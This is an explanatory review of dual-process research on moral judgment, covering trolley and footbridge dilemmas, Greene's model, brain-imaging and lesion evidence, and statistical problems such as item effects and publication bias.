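# Intuition, deliberation and human moral judgment: the dual-process model, its evidence, and what it predicts for language models

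## Sacrificial dilemmas, intuition and deliberation

Researchers who study intuition and deliberation in moral judgment ask whether thinking longer about a moral problem changes people's verdicts, and whether it improves them. Psychologists have mostly studied this with sacrificial dilemmas, invented scenarios in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. According to the best-known theory, the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model, quick intuition tends to produce verdicts based on rights and duties, while slower deliberation tends to favour the greater good.

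### Switch and Footbridge

The scenarios come from philosophy. Philippa Foot devised the runaway trolley in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge. Thomson wanted to know why a driver may turn a trolley onto one person to save five, when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy person to save five patients. The lecture notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* quote her description of the puzzle. Psychologists instead used the cases to study what goes on in people's minds as they answer.

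*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used versions typical of the research. In Switch, a man beside a railway sees an empty boxcar running out of control. Five people are on the main track, and one person is on a side track that never rejoins it. The boxcar will kill the five unless the man flips a switch to send it onto the side track, where it will kill the one.

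In Footbridge, the man stands on a bridge above the track, and the boxcar is again heading for five people. A large person next to him is heavy enough to slow the boxcar, but the man himself is too light. If he pushes the large person off the bridge, the boxcar will kill that person and slow down before it reaches the five.

Most people approve of flipping the switch, and far fewer approve of the push. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked website visitors whether each act was morally permissible, and 89% said yes for Switch and 11% for Footbridge. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with 6,842 people and found 71% and 17%. Awad and colleagues surveyed 70,000 people in 42 countries and found averages of 81% and 51%.

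The order of the two cases is among the most secure findings in moral psychology. It held in every country that Awad and colleagues studied, and *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) found it again in English and Chinese samples. The levels of approval are much less secure. Awad and colleagues asked what the man should do, while the other two teams asked what was permissible. Awad and colleagues' volunteers were also unusual, since three quarters of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves were men and three quarters were under 32. Answers can also differ when respondents are asked what they would do themselves. Jiang and Harvey cite an earlier study in which 85% said they would act but only 65% thought acting permissible. A statement that "most people" approve or disapprove of a sacrifice therefore means little without the wording of the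 question and some description of who answered it.

The gap is also hard to explain because the two cases differ in several ways at once. In Footbridge the victim's death is the means of saving the five, while in Switch it is a side effect. Footbridge also involves shoving someone. Hauser and colleagues isolated the distinction between means and side effect with another pair of scenarios in which the agent only throws a switch. Approval was 56% when the harm was a means and 72% when it was a side effect, a real difference but much smaller than the 78 points between Switch and Footbridge. Physical force seems to matter too. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) collected data in 45 countries and found that people rated a sacrifice less acceptable when it required personal force, in Eastern, Southern and Western samples alike.

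### What the labels mean

Psychologists call approving the sacrifice the "utilitarian" response, after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. They call rejecting it the "deontological" response, after theories on which rights and duties can forbid an act even when it would do more good. Some writers prefer "consequentialist" to "utilitarian", but in this research the two words are interchangeable.

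Both labels describe answers, not the motives behind them. As Bago and colleagues point out, a response can be consistent with utilitarianism without coming from utilitarian principles. Gawronski and Ng (2024) give the example of psychopathy in *Beyond Trolleyology*. People with high levels of psychopathy give more utilitarian responses than others, probably because they mind harming the victim less, rather than because they care more about the general welfare. Researchers cannot distinguish these two explanations from a simple choice between sacrificing and refraining.

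Deontological responses are ambiguous as well, since refusing the sacrifice usually means doing nothing. In the original Footbridge, someone who thinks killing is wrong and someone who simply dislikes intervening will both refuse to push. Gawronski and Ng imagine a changed version in which a man is already falling into the trolley's path, where his body would save the five, and a bystander could catch his arm. The person who objects to killing may well think the bystander should catch him, while the person who dislikes intervening will let him fall.

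The labels also fit the philosophical theories loosely. The doctrine of double effect, which many deontologists accept, holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect may be permissible where causing the same harm as a means would not be, so a person can accept the doctrine and still flip the switch. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane note in *Moral Dilemmas* that most philosophers think flipping the switch is right, which plainly does not make them utilitarians.

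People's stated reasons are not enough to explain their moral judgments. When Hauser and colleagues asked respondents to justify their verdicts in writing, most gave no justification that could account for the pattern of their answers.

### Intuition and deliberation

Dual-process theories divide thinking into two types. The usual definitions come from the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, and *Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD to test predictions* includes an adapted version of their summary. Type 1 processing, called intuition here, runs autonomously and does not need working memory, the limited capacity for holding and manipulating information in mind. Type 2 processing, or deliberation, needs working memory and lets a person simulate possibilities that differ from what is in front of them.

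Evans and Stanovich treat other familiar contrasts, such as fast versus slow and unconscious versus conscious, as typical correlates rather than defining features. Response time is therefore only a rough guide to whether someone used working memory. Intuition is also distinct from emotion. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a critical review of dual-process theories, points out that the more careful recent versions no longer equate the two, though popular accounts often do.

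Theorists also disagree about how the two types of processing interact. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* sorts the theories into two groups. In corrective (or "default-interventionist") models, intuition supplies a first answer, which deliberation may then change. In parallel models, both processes start together and compete to determine the response.

In Footbridge, the corrective model implies that everyone begins with an intuitive "don't push" and that those who end up approving the push have overridden this response through deliberation. The parallel model implies no such order, because people start calculating that five deaths are worse than one from the outset. Accounts of Greene's theory disagree about which model it is. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, describes a strong intuitive response to Footbridge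 that later deliberation rarely overrides. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe processes that run in parallel and separately contribute to the judgment. The difference matters when researchers ask people for a first answer and then a second, because only the corrective model requires people who give a utilitarian answer to have started with the opposite one.

On either model, people can feel torn over a dilemma without intuition favouring one option and deliberation the other. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane give the example of a hospital director who must decide which of two dying boys receives the only available liver. The choice is agonising, yet the same value, and presumably the same mental process, supports each option.

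### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot observe deliberation directly, so they infer its role from behaviour, such as how long people take to respond. If utilitarian responses need deliberation, they should be slower on average. But people decide for themselves how long to spend, and they slow down for many reasons. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane report that serious moral conflict lengthens response times and lowers confidence. A slow answer may therefore come from someone who found the two options closely matched, whichever they chose.

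A second approach is to change how much people deliberate and see whether their answers change. In the standard treatments Rehren describes, researchers impose a deadline or a delay, instruct people to think carefully, tire them beforehand, or give them a second task to do at the same time, such as remembering a pattern of dots on a four-by-four grid. The second task, known as cognitive load, is meant to occupy working memory.

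The third approach is to compare how dilemmas are judged by people who are more and less inclined to reflect. Researchers measure this inclination with a questionnaire or with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong.

Only the experiments that change deliberation support a causal claim directly. They randomly assign people to answer with or without a deadline, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. If their verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the deadline caused the difference. Comparisons between reflective and unreflective people aren't randomized, and reflective people may also differ in schooling, religion or temperament, any of which could shape their moral views. Response times have the same weakness, since whatever makes a person slow may also make them choose one answer over the other.

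Even a good experiment shows only that the deadline affected people's judgments. To conclude that deliberation affects them, a researcher must also assume that the deadline reduced deliberation and did little else. The deadline might also have kept people from reading the scenario properly. Many of the experiments that Rehren collected did not check whether the treatment had worked as intended.

### Reading the statistics

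An invented experiment illustrates a few statistical terms that recur throughout this research. Suppose 100 people judge a dilemma under time pressure and 40 approve the sacrifice, while 50 approve in a second group of 100 with no time limit.

The *odds ratio* compares the odds of approval in the two groups. The odds are 50 to 50 without the deadline and 40 to 60 with it, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

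The *standardized mean difference* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. It is usually reported as Hedges' *g*, which includes a small correction for sample size; Cohen's *d* omits the correction. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. To combine studies that collected yes-or-no answers with studies that used rating scales, researchers can convert an odds ratio to a standardized mean difference by multiplying its natural logarithm by about 0.55. An odds ratio of 1.5 becomes a *g* of 0.22.

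A *95% confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In the invented experiment, it runs from −0.09 to 0.53. This range includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, even though approval differed by ten percentage points. A researcher would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point shift of this kind, but the studies in Rehren's collection had an average of about 195 participants.

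*Publication bias* arises when studies with significant results are more likely to be published than studies without them. An experiment with 200 participants reaches significance only if its estimate is about 0.31 or more. If journals published only such results, the average published estimate would be above 0.31 even if the true effect were 0.22, or if it were zero and only chance results in the expected direction appeared.

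Estimates often shrink when large teams repeat earlier work. Klein and colleagues found a difference between Switch and Footbridge of *d* = 1.35 (interval 1.28 to 1.41), compared with 2.50 in the original data, which is still a very large effect. An effect of 0.22 could shrink much less before becoming negligible.

### More utilitarian, or more accurate?

By counting responses, experiments can show, at least in principle, whether deliberation makes verdicts more utilitarian. Whether it makes them more accurate is a different question, but people easily confuse the two, partly because of the history of dual-process theories. Varga and Hamburger (2014), in *Beyond type 1 vs. type 2 processing*, describe a "received view" on which Type 2 processing is simply the better kind, closer to the standards of correct reasoning. That view developed around problems in logic and probability, where the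 experimenter knows the right answer, whereas Footbridge has no established answer against which to score verdicts.

If an experiment showed that deliberation raises approval of the push from 20% to 30%, a convinced utilitarian would say that ten more people in every hundred had reached the right answer, while someone who regards the push as murder would say that those ten had talked themselves into approving of murder. A larger sample would not settle their disagreement, because they accept the same data and disagree about whether the push is wrong.

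Deliberation could also improve verdicts without changing the average. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite studies that tracked people's preferences over time and found that some moved from a utilitarian leaning to a deontological answer, while others moved the other way. If both groups were correcting mistakes, a count of utilitarian responses would not show the improvement. They suggest that reasoning mainly lets people take more considerations into account. In one study they describe, only participants with high working memory capacity gave different verdicts depending on whether the victim would have died anyway. To many people this looks like better judgment, though a critic could deny that killing someone is more permissible because they are doomed. A test of accuracy needs a standard that does not presuppose the answer to the dilemma, such as whether a person treats like cases alike.

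## Greene's dual-process model and its brain evidence

The idea that deliberation makes verdicts more utilitarian comes from Greene's proposal about what happens in people's minds when they read a case like Footbridge. He first supported it with brain scans but now relies more on studies of people with brain damage. The proposal has several parts, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

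### How the model works

Greene and his colleagues developed the model in the early 2000s, and Greene and Young (2020) restate it in a review of the neuroscience of morality. According to the model, the thought of pushing a man to his death in Footbridge triggers an automatic feeling against the act. This feeling depends on the kind of act it is, not on how many people it would save. At the same time or soon afterwards, the person works out the costs and benefits and sees that one death is better than five. The two responses conflict. To approve of the push, the person has to use cognitive control, the effortful capacity to hold back a strong automatic response, and most people don't. In Switch the automatic feeling is weak, so the calculation meets little resistance and most people approve.

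This explanation does not require people to be following any moral principle, which Greene saw as an advantage. In a variant of Switch that Thomson devised, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still kill the five if the body of the one person did not stop it. Most people still approve of flipping the switch, even though doing so uses that person as a means, much as the push in Footbridge uses the large man. A principle against using people as a means therefore does not by itself explain why people judge the two cases differently. Greene (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, argued from cases like this that no readily accessible set of principles accounts for people's answers. An alarm that responds to shoving easily explains the loop case. It explains less well the smaller gap that Hauser and colleagues found between harm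 as a means and harm as a side effect, since the agent only throws a switch in both of their scenarios.

The model makes two predictions that are easily confused. If an alarm keeps people from approving of the push, people with a weak alarm should approve more often. If approval takes effortful thought, people whose minds are occupied should approve less often. Greene tested this in 2008 by giving participants another task to do at the same time. Only the second prediction concerns deliberation, since people high in psychopathy, for instance, may approve of more sacrifices without thinking any harder.

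### The scans of 2001 and 2004

The 2001 study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. In each of two experiments, nine undergraduates read 60 dilemmas in the scanner, some moral and some about choices such as whether to travel by bus or train. They pressed a button to judge each proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The researchers had sorted the moral dilemmas into "personal" ones resembling Footbridge and "impersonal" ones resembling Switch.

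Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, which earlier imaging studies had linked to emotion. They produced less activity in parts of the parietal and frontal lobes linked to working memory. The second experiment replicated these results, except for the lower activity in the frontal working-memory area. Its participants also took longer to approve of acts in personal dilemmas than to reject them.

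All the imaging comparisons were between types of dilemma, so they showed that people's brains respond differently to cases like Footbridge or stealing one person's organs to save five than to cases like Switch or keeping the cash from a lost wallet. They did not show that people who approved of the push in Footbridge used different brain regions from people who rejected it. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) make this point in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a long critique of the model. Greene's team had themselves described their result as a correlation between features of the dilemmas and patterns of brain activity and response time, although they thought the response times suggested that emotion influenced the answers.

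*The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004) focused on personal dilemmas. Greene's team first compared difficult dilemmas with easy ones. In a typical difficult case, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding unless someone smothers a crying baby. Difficult dilemmas produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which the team interpreted as a sign of conflict between two responses. They also produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, which the team associated with abstract reasoning and control. The team then compared utilitarian with deontological answers to personal dilemmas and found that parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex were more active when participants approved of the sacrifice.

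Of the early scan results, that second comparison comes closest to linking utilitarian answers with deliberation. But as Quinlan and Cohen note, the team reported no matching increase in emotional regions when participants rejected the sacrifice, and relied on the 2001 contrast between types of dilemma to link those answers with emotion. An area near the back of the brain that the team had associated with emotion was more active for utilitarian answers. The team conceded that this challenged any simple pairing of utilitarian answers with cognition and deontological answers with emotion.

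Greene and Young describe a 2014 brain-scanning study by Amitai Shenhav and Greene that partly filled this gap. Activity in the amygdala, a structure central to emotional learning, rose with participants' reported feelings about harmful acts and predicted deontological answers. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when the researchers told participants to consider only the outcomes. This suggests that the region helps people compare outcomes, but it doesn't show that people who answer freely will become more utilitarian if they think for longer.

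### Inferring mental processes from active regions

All these interpretations depend on reverse inference, in which a researcher observes activity in a brain region and concludes that a particular mental process took place. The inference is stronger when the region is more selective for that process. Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve emotion and 10% of tasks that don't, and half of all tasks involve emotion. Activity in the region then raises the probability that a task involves emotion from 50% to 89%. If the region is instead active in 60% of the tasks without emotion, the probability rises only to 57%.

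The philosopher Colin Klein (not the Klein of *Many Labs 2*) objected that the regions in Greene's studies serve many functions, which puts them closer to the 57% case. Quinlan and Cohen quote his conclusion that the imaging evidence is "an extremely weak test of the dual-track hypothesis". They add that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is involved in working memory and decisions of all kinds, and that the anterior cingulate cortex may detect errors rather than conflict.

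Greene has since changed his mind about the regions he called emotional in 2001. He and Young now identify them as most of the default mode network, which people use to picture things that are not in front of them, such as memories and imagined futures. They now think the stronger response to personal dilemmas mainly reflects this picturing. The 2001 study included a small additional experiment with five people, in which emotionally charged words caused no significant activity in these regions. The team took this to mean that emotional wording alone could not explain their main result. The lack of activity is also consistent with the regions not being mainly concerned with emotion.

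Visual imagery and emotion may still be connected, since a vividly imagined death is presumably more upsetting. Greene and Young cite a 2012 study in which more visual thinkers gave fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, and disrupting people's visual imagery made utilitarian answers more common. But the 2001 scans alone no longer provide much evidence of an emotional alarm.

### Patients with ventromedial damage

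Brain damage gives better evidence about causes, because it can show whether people need a region to judge normally. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports on six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The researchers had direct evidence that the patients' emotions were impaired. All six had abnormally weak bodily responses to emotionally charged pictures, and a clinician who did not know the hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt as impaired. Their general intelligence and reasoning were largely intact.

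The patients answered 50 scenarios, most of them adapted from Greene's, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Each scenario ended with a question about what the respondent would do. The groups did not differ significantly on non-moral or impersonal scenarios. But on 13 "high-conflict" personal scenarios, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. For example, if 20% of healthy people approved, about 54% of the patients would.

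Eight other personal scenarios involved a terrible act with little to justify it, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. All six patients rejected the act in every case. Healthy raters had found these scenarios about as emotional as the high-conflict ones, so the patients had not simply become willing to do anything that other people find upsetting. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the norms against harming others and in favour of saving more lives, but lacked the feeling that influences most people when those norms conflict.

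The study had only six patients, and the comparison with the healthy group on high-conflict scenarios was just significant (p = 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons). But Greene and Young cite a second team who found the same tendency in ventromedial patients, and an earlier study in which people with frontotemporal dementia, which blunts emotion, were unusually likely to approve of the push in Footbridge. Drug studies provide some further support. Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases emotional reactivity in the short term, made deontological answers more common, while the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam had the opposite effect.

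The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza nevertheless thought that the 2007 finding counted against Greene. He had linked utilitarian answers to reasoning and control in the prefrontal cortex, so damage there should have made such answers rarer. Greene replied in *Why are VMPFC Patients More Utilitarian?* (2007) that the effect depends on which part is damaged. In Quinlan and Cohen's summary, he argued that the patients had lost a medial area that contributes the emotional response but kept a lateral area that can do the cost-benefit reasoning, so they had no conflicting emotional response to override.

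In *Response to Greene*, Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007) countered that the lateral areas support working memory and control in general, and attributed the patients' answers to a loss of the feelings that motivate people to help and protect others. They also objected that the 2004 scans had not linked utilitarian answers to the particular lateral area Greene now relied on.

Greene seems to have the stronger argument about what his model predicts. If an alarm holds people back from the push, people without one should approve of pushing more often, and Koenigs and colleagues made the same prediction. They added that if emotion merely follows from moral judgments, the patients should answer like everyone else. A testable prediction like this weakens Quinlan and Cohen's charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, at least as it applies to the alarm.

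Moll and de Oliveira-Souza's doubts about the other half of the model, the part about deliberation, are harder to dismiss. The patients' answers are evidence that emotion makes people less willing to approve of certain sacrifices, which could be true even if deliberation changed nobody's mind. The answers don't show that the patients deliberated more than other people, or at all, because it takes very little thought to see that five deaths are worse than one.

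### Damage that makes people less utilitarian

Later studies found that some brain damage has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the same 50 scenarios, with small changes for British readers, to five men with damage to the hippocampus and 11 healthy men. The hippocampus is important for memory and for imagining scenes. The patients approved of the utilitarian options less often than the healthy men did. They also showed more emotional arousal, measured by skin conductance, and said they had decided on emotional instinct.

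Yet tests found no deficit in these patients' working memory or executive functions, the abilities used to plan and control responses. If a utilitarian answer required only enough working memory to add up the harms and benefits and enough control to hold back a feeling, these patients should have given such answers as often as other people. McCormick and colleagues think the patients had trouble visualising the scenario and its consequences, so nothing countered their aversion to the act.

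Greene and Young call the result surprising but accept much the same explanation. They also cite a study of people with amnesia that did not find the effect. The result is in some tension with the 2012 finding that disrupting visual imagery made people more utilitarian. Perhaps picturing the victim and picturing the people saved have opposite effects, though that would need testing.

Evidence from the amygdala fits the original model less well. In that model the amygdala helps to raise the alarm, so damage there should make people more utilitarian. van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, found the reverse in people with damage to one part of it. Healthy participants frequently chose to sacrifice one person to save many others, while the patients refused even when thousands would die. There were only five patients,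 according to Utrecht University's *People with damage to small area of the brain lack willingness*, so the sample was again tiny. Other parts of the amygdala may still raise an alarm, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a simple division in which the amygdala produces deontological answers and the prefrontal cortex utilitarian ones.

### How the model has changed

In *Our multi system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) hoped that researchers would come to see the two processes as part of a larger set of psychological systems, and did not offer them as a complete theory. In a reply to other critics, Greene insisted that the model does not depend on the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas. Several later revisions change the model further, and some weaken the link between deliberation and utilitarian answers.

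In his 2013 book *Moral Tribes* and 2014 article *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene compared moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well in familiar conditions, while manual mode is slower but lets the photographer adjust to unusual ones. Greene used the comparison to argue that people should sometimes trust deliberation over intuition. He still associated manual mode with weighing harms and benefits, so this version of his model also predicts that more deliberation yields more utilitarian verdicts in cases like Footbridge. The analogy alone does not imply this, since a photographer can take any sort of picture in manual mode and a person can reason their way to a rule against killing.

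In 2013, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed a more precise account, which Greene and Young call an important theoretical development. Cushman and Crockett replaced the contrast between emotion and reason with a contrast between two ways of assigning value to an act, known in research on learning as model-free and model-based.

A model-free system stores a value for each kind of action and adjusts it after experience. In a standard version, if the stored value is *Q* and the action brings a reward or punishment *r*, the new value is *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*), where *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If a child is scolded (*r* = −1) each time they push someone, and *Q* starts at 0 with *α* = 0.2, the value of pushing falls to −0.2, then −0.36, then −0.49. Years later, pushing someone off a footbridge may still feel wrong "in itself", because the stored value doesn't depend on the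 five people on the track. Few people have been punished in this way for using railway switches, so that action probably has no similarly negative value.

A model-based system scores an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability given that action, then adding up the results. If each death counts as −1 and the outcomes are certain, pushing scores −1 and standing still scores −5, so pushing scores higher. Both systems use values, so someone who approves of the push may care intensely about the five people. McCormick and colleagues' patients may have relied on stored action values because they struggled to imagine outcomes, and van Honk and colleagues attribute their result to a failure of model-based calculation.

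This account predicts a weaker effect of deliberation. Working through outcomes usually takes more effort than consulting a stored value, so deliberation should often favour the utilitarian response. But the outcomes in Footbridge are simple enough that people may need very little deliberation to compare them. With further thought, people could also think of outcomes that count against pushing, such as the chance that the man's body fails to stop the trolley.

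Shenhav and Greene's 2014 scans led to another change in the model. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was most active when participants had to judge an act all things considered, and Greene and Young now suggest that it weighs the amygdala's negative signal against the value of the greater good. Quinlan and Cohen object that it is unclear how this role fits into the original model, in which control overrides emotion. The new role also makes the results from the 2007 patients harder to interpret, since damage to an area that weighs both considerations might be expected to disturb the use of both. If people weigh the two signals, deliberation will make them more utilitarian only when it adds more to the case for saving the five than to the case against killing the one.

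In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) gave up the claim that sacrificial dilemmas set a fast process against a slow one, accepting that the psychologist Wim De Neys had made a compelling case against it. He still holds that these dilemmas engage distinct processes that generate conflicting emotional and rational responses, and he cites the lesion studies as the most notable evidence.

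That position is coherent, because two processes can be distinct without differing in speed. *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition*, a set of lecture notes, calls processes distinct when different conditions influence whether each occurs. Brain damage that weakens an emotional response but spares cost-benefit reasoning would be one such condition. But if people can reach the utilitarian response as quickly as the deontological one, they don't need extra time to reach it. Deliberation might still help someone resist a strong emotional response, though the 2023 version no longer implies that people who think longer will give more utilitarian verdicts.

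## How the choice of dilemmas shapes the results

The claim about speed that Greene gave up in 2023 was first based on response times from the 2001 brain-scanning study. In 2009 other researchers showed that a few unusual scenarios had produced the pattern in those times. The same problem can arise in any study of moral dilemmas, because researchers want to learn about a kind of situation but can only ask people about particular stories.

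### Personal and impersonal dilemmas

Brain scans are too noisy for a comparison of Switch and Footbridge alone, as Greene later explained in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009). His team therefore needed a set of scenarios resembling each one, and to build the sets, they had to guess which features of Footbridge make people object to the push.

Two people independently checked each moral dilemma against the team's guess. They classed it as personal if the proposed act met three conditions:

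- it was likely to cause serious bodily harm;
- the harm would fall on a particular person or on members of a particular group;
- the harm would not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else.

Greene and his colleagues classed every other moral dilemma as impersonal. Footbridge meets all three conditions, while Switch fails the last. They reasoned that someone who diverts a trolley only "edits" a harm already on its way, whereas someone who pushes a man "authors" a new one.

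Both the personal and impersonal sets were very mixed. A dilemma counted as impersonal if it failed any one condition, so that set included Switch, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy expected to cause more deaths than its alternatives. The conditions for a personal dilemma didn't require the harm to do any good, so that set included acts with no serious argument in their favour as well as real conflicts, such as whether to throw people off a sinking lifeboat. The team called the distinction a "first cut" and expected to revise it.

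### The response-time result

The team predicted that people would be slow to approve of acts in personal dilemmas, because they would have to answer against their emotional response. They compared this to the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. The nine participants in the second experiment took significantly longer to approve of personal acts than to reject them. Their times for approving and rejecting did not differ significantly in the impersonal or non-moral dilemmas.

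Few people approve of the push in Footbridge, so those who do might be slow simply because their answer is unusual. To test this, Greene's team had included scenarios like the crying baby, in which most participants approved of the killing. Those approvals were also slower than the usual rejections in cases like Footbridge. This addressed the alternative explanation, but it meant comparing answers to different stories.

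In *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reexamined the data one scenario at a time. As Quinlan and Cohen describe it, there were a small number of dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the act. Once McGuire and colleagues removed these, the predicted pattern disappeared, and participants were simply slower to judge personal dilemmas than impersonal ones. McGuire and colleagues concluded that neither the personal/impersonal distinction nor the dual-process theory still had adequate support.

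Greene called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work" and agreed that the original effect was an artifact and that the response times did not support his theory. Liane Young, a co-author of the 2007 study of ventromedial patients, had already found the problem in a similar reanalysis of her own.

Greene did not accept that the faulty scenarios undermined the dual-process theory. He argued that the theory concerns how people arrive at their answers, while the personal/impersonal distinction was a guess about which features of a scenario set off the emotional response, so either could be right even if the other were wrong. He also cited newer evidence that did not depend on those scenarios, including the patient studies and a 2008 experiment in which a second task slowed utilitarian responses but not deontological ones. That experiment used only dilemmas with a clear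 benefit on one side and real disagreement among respondents.

Greene was right that the theory and the distinction are separate, but the 2001 study had lost its main evidence that emotion influences people's answers rather than just accompanying them.

Greene also had to explain why utilitarian responses to real conflicts were no slower than deontological ones. In the 2008 data, people who often gave utilitarian responses gave them faster than deontological ones when they had no second task, while other people showed the opposite pattern. Greene suggested that some additional process makes frequent utilitarians faster, but left the question to future research.

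### How two scenarios can create an effect

An item effect is a difference that comes from the particular scenarios in a study, not from the category they are meant to represent. The invented figures below show how one can arise. Twenty people judge each of six personal dilemmas.

| Scenario | People who approve | Average time to approve | People who reject | Average time to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
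| Crying baby | 10 | 7 s | 10 | 7 s |
| Sinking lifeboat | 10 | 6 s | 10 | 6 s |
| Trapped miners | 10 | 6 s | 10 | 6 s |
| Damaged submarine | 10 | 5 s | 10 | 5 s |
| Killing an unwanted baby | 0 | – | 20 | 3 s |
| Killing a disliked boss | 0 | – | 20 | 3 s |
| **All six** | **40** | **6.0 s** | **80** | **4.5 s** |

In the first four scenarios, people take exactly as long to approve as to reject. The last two aren't dilemmas, and everyone quickly rejects the killing. Those 40 quick rejections lower the average time for rejecting from 6.0 to 4.5 seconds, while the average for approving stays the same because nobody approves. If the impersonal set contains no scenarios like these, the researcher will find that approvals are slower than rejections only in personal dilemmas. This matches Greene's prediction, even though approving didn't take longer than rejecting in any of the six scenarios.

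Testing more people would not have solved the problem. With 2,000 people per scenario, the same two stories would produce the same 1.5-second gap, and the researcher would be even more confident in it.

### Scenarios as a sample

Psychologists treat the people in a study as a sample from a larger population and allow for the chance that other people would have answered differently. They should treat scenarios the same way if they want to draw conclusions about personal dilemmas in general. In the 2001 imaging analysis, Greene and his colleagues allowed for chance differences between participants but not between scenarios.

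The size of the problem depends on how much scenarios vary. Suppose approval rates within each category have a standard deviation of *σ*, and a researcher uses *m* scenarios per category. The difference between the two category averages has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true value) of at least *σ*√(2/*m*), however many people take part. If *σ* is 20 percentage points and there are eight scenarios per category, that minimum is 10 points. Since a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, the categories could easily differ by 15 points just because of the stories the researcher happened to write. With 32 scenarios per category, the minimum falls to 5 points.

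A mixed-effects model deals with this by estimating how much answers vary between people and between scenarios, and counting both as sources of uncertainty. A simpler check is an item analysis, in which the researcher averages everyone's answers to each scenario and treats each scenario as one data point. McGuire and colleagues recommended item analyses. Greene agreed, and pointed out that the 2008 experiment and the 2007 study of ventromedial patients had both found their effects consistently across scenarios.

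This problem affects experiments on deliberation less if everyone judges the same scenarios. A scenario in which most people reject the proposed action lowers approval with or without a deadline, so it cannot by itself create a difference between the two groups. But the deadline may matter more for some scenarios than for others. If its effect has a standard deviation of *τ* across scenarios, the standard error of the average effect over *m* scenarios is at least *τ*/√*m*. A researcher who uses a single dilemma cannot estimate *τ*, and so has no basis for saying how far the result extends to other dilemmas.

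Researchers write scenarios for a purpose or borrow them from earlier studies, so the scenarios are not a random sample. A good statistical model therefore supports conclusions about the kind of dilemmas that moral psychologists write, which may not be the kind that people face in life. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane warn against assuming that sacrificial dilemmas are typical of moral dilemmas.

### Features that change people's answers

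The scenarios left after removing the pseudo-dilemmas still differ in many ways. In *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, Klenk (2021) reviewed 53 articles and listed 36 situational factors that affected people's answers without changing which option was the utilitarian one. Some concerned the respondent's condition, such as stress or blood alcohol. Others were features of the scenario, and the pairs below illustrate four of these. The last column gives each effect size as a standardized mean difference.

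| Feature | Version that fewer people approve | Version that more people approve | Klenk's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical force | A bystander pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. | A bystander flips a switch that opens a trapdoor under him. | 1.27 (4 studies, 663 people) |
| Means or side effect | A trolley turned onto a looping side track stops only because it hits a man. | A heavy object behind the man would stop the trolley anyway. | 0.69 (1 study, 36 people) |
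| Benefit to the agent | A sailor in a safe boat pushes a passenger off an overloaded lifeboat to save the rest. | A sailor in the overloaded lifeboat does the same and also survives. | 0.72 (1 study, 120 people) |
| The victim's prospects | The passenger would otherwise have lived. | The passenger was already certain to die before rescue came. | 0.75 (1 study, 113 people) |

In the 2001 version of the crying baby dilemma, the soldiers would kill the parent and the baby as well as the others in hiding. Unlike in Footbridge, then, the person who kills also saves their own life, and the victim would die anyway. Most participants approved of smothering the baby, perhaps for these reasons. Comparing the two dilemmas cannot separate the effects of these differences from any effect of emotion or deliberation.

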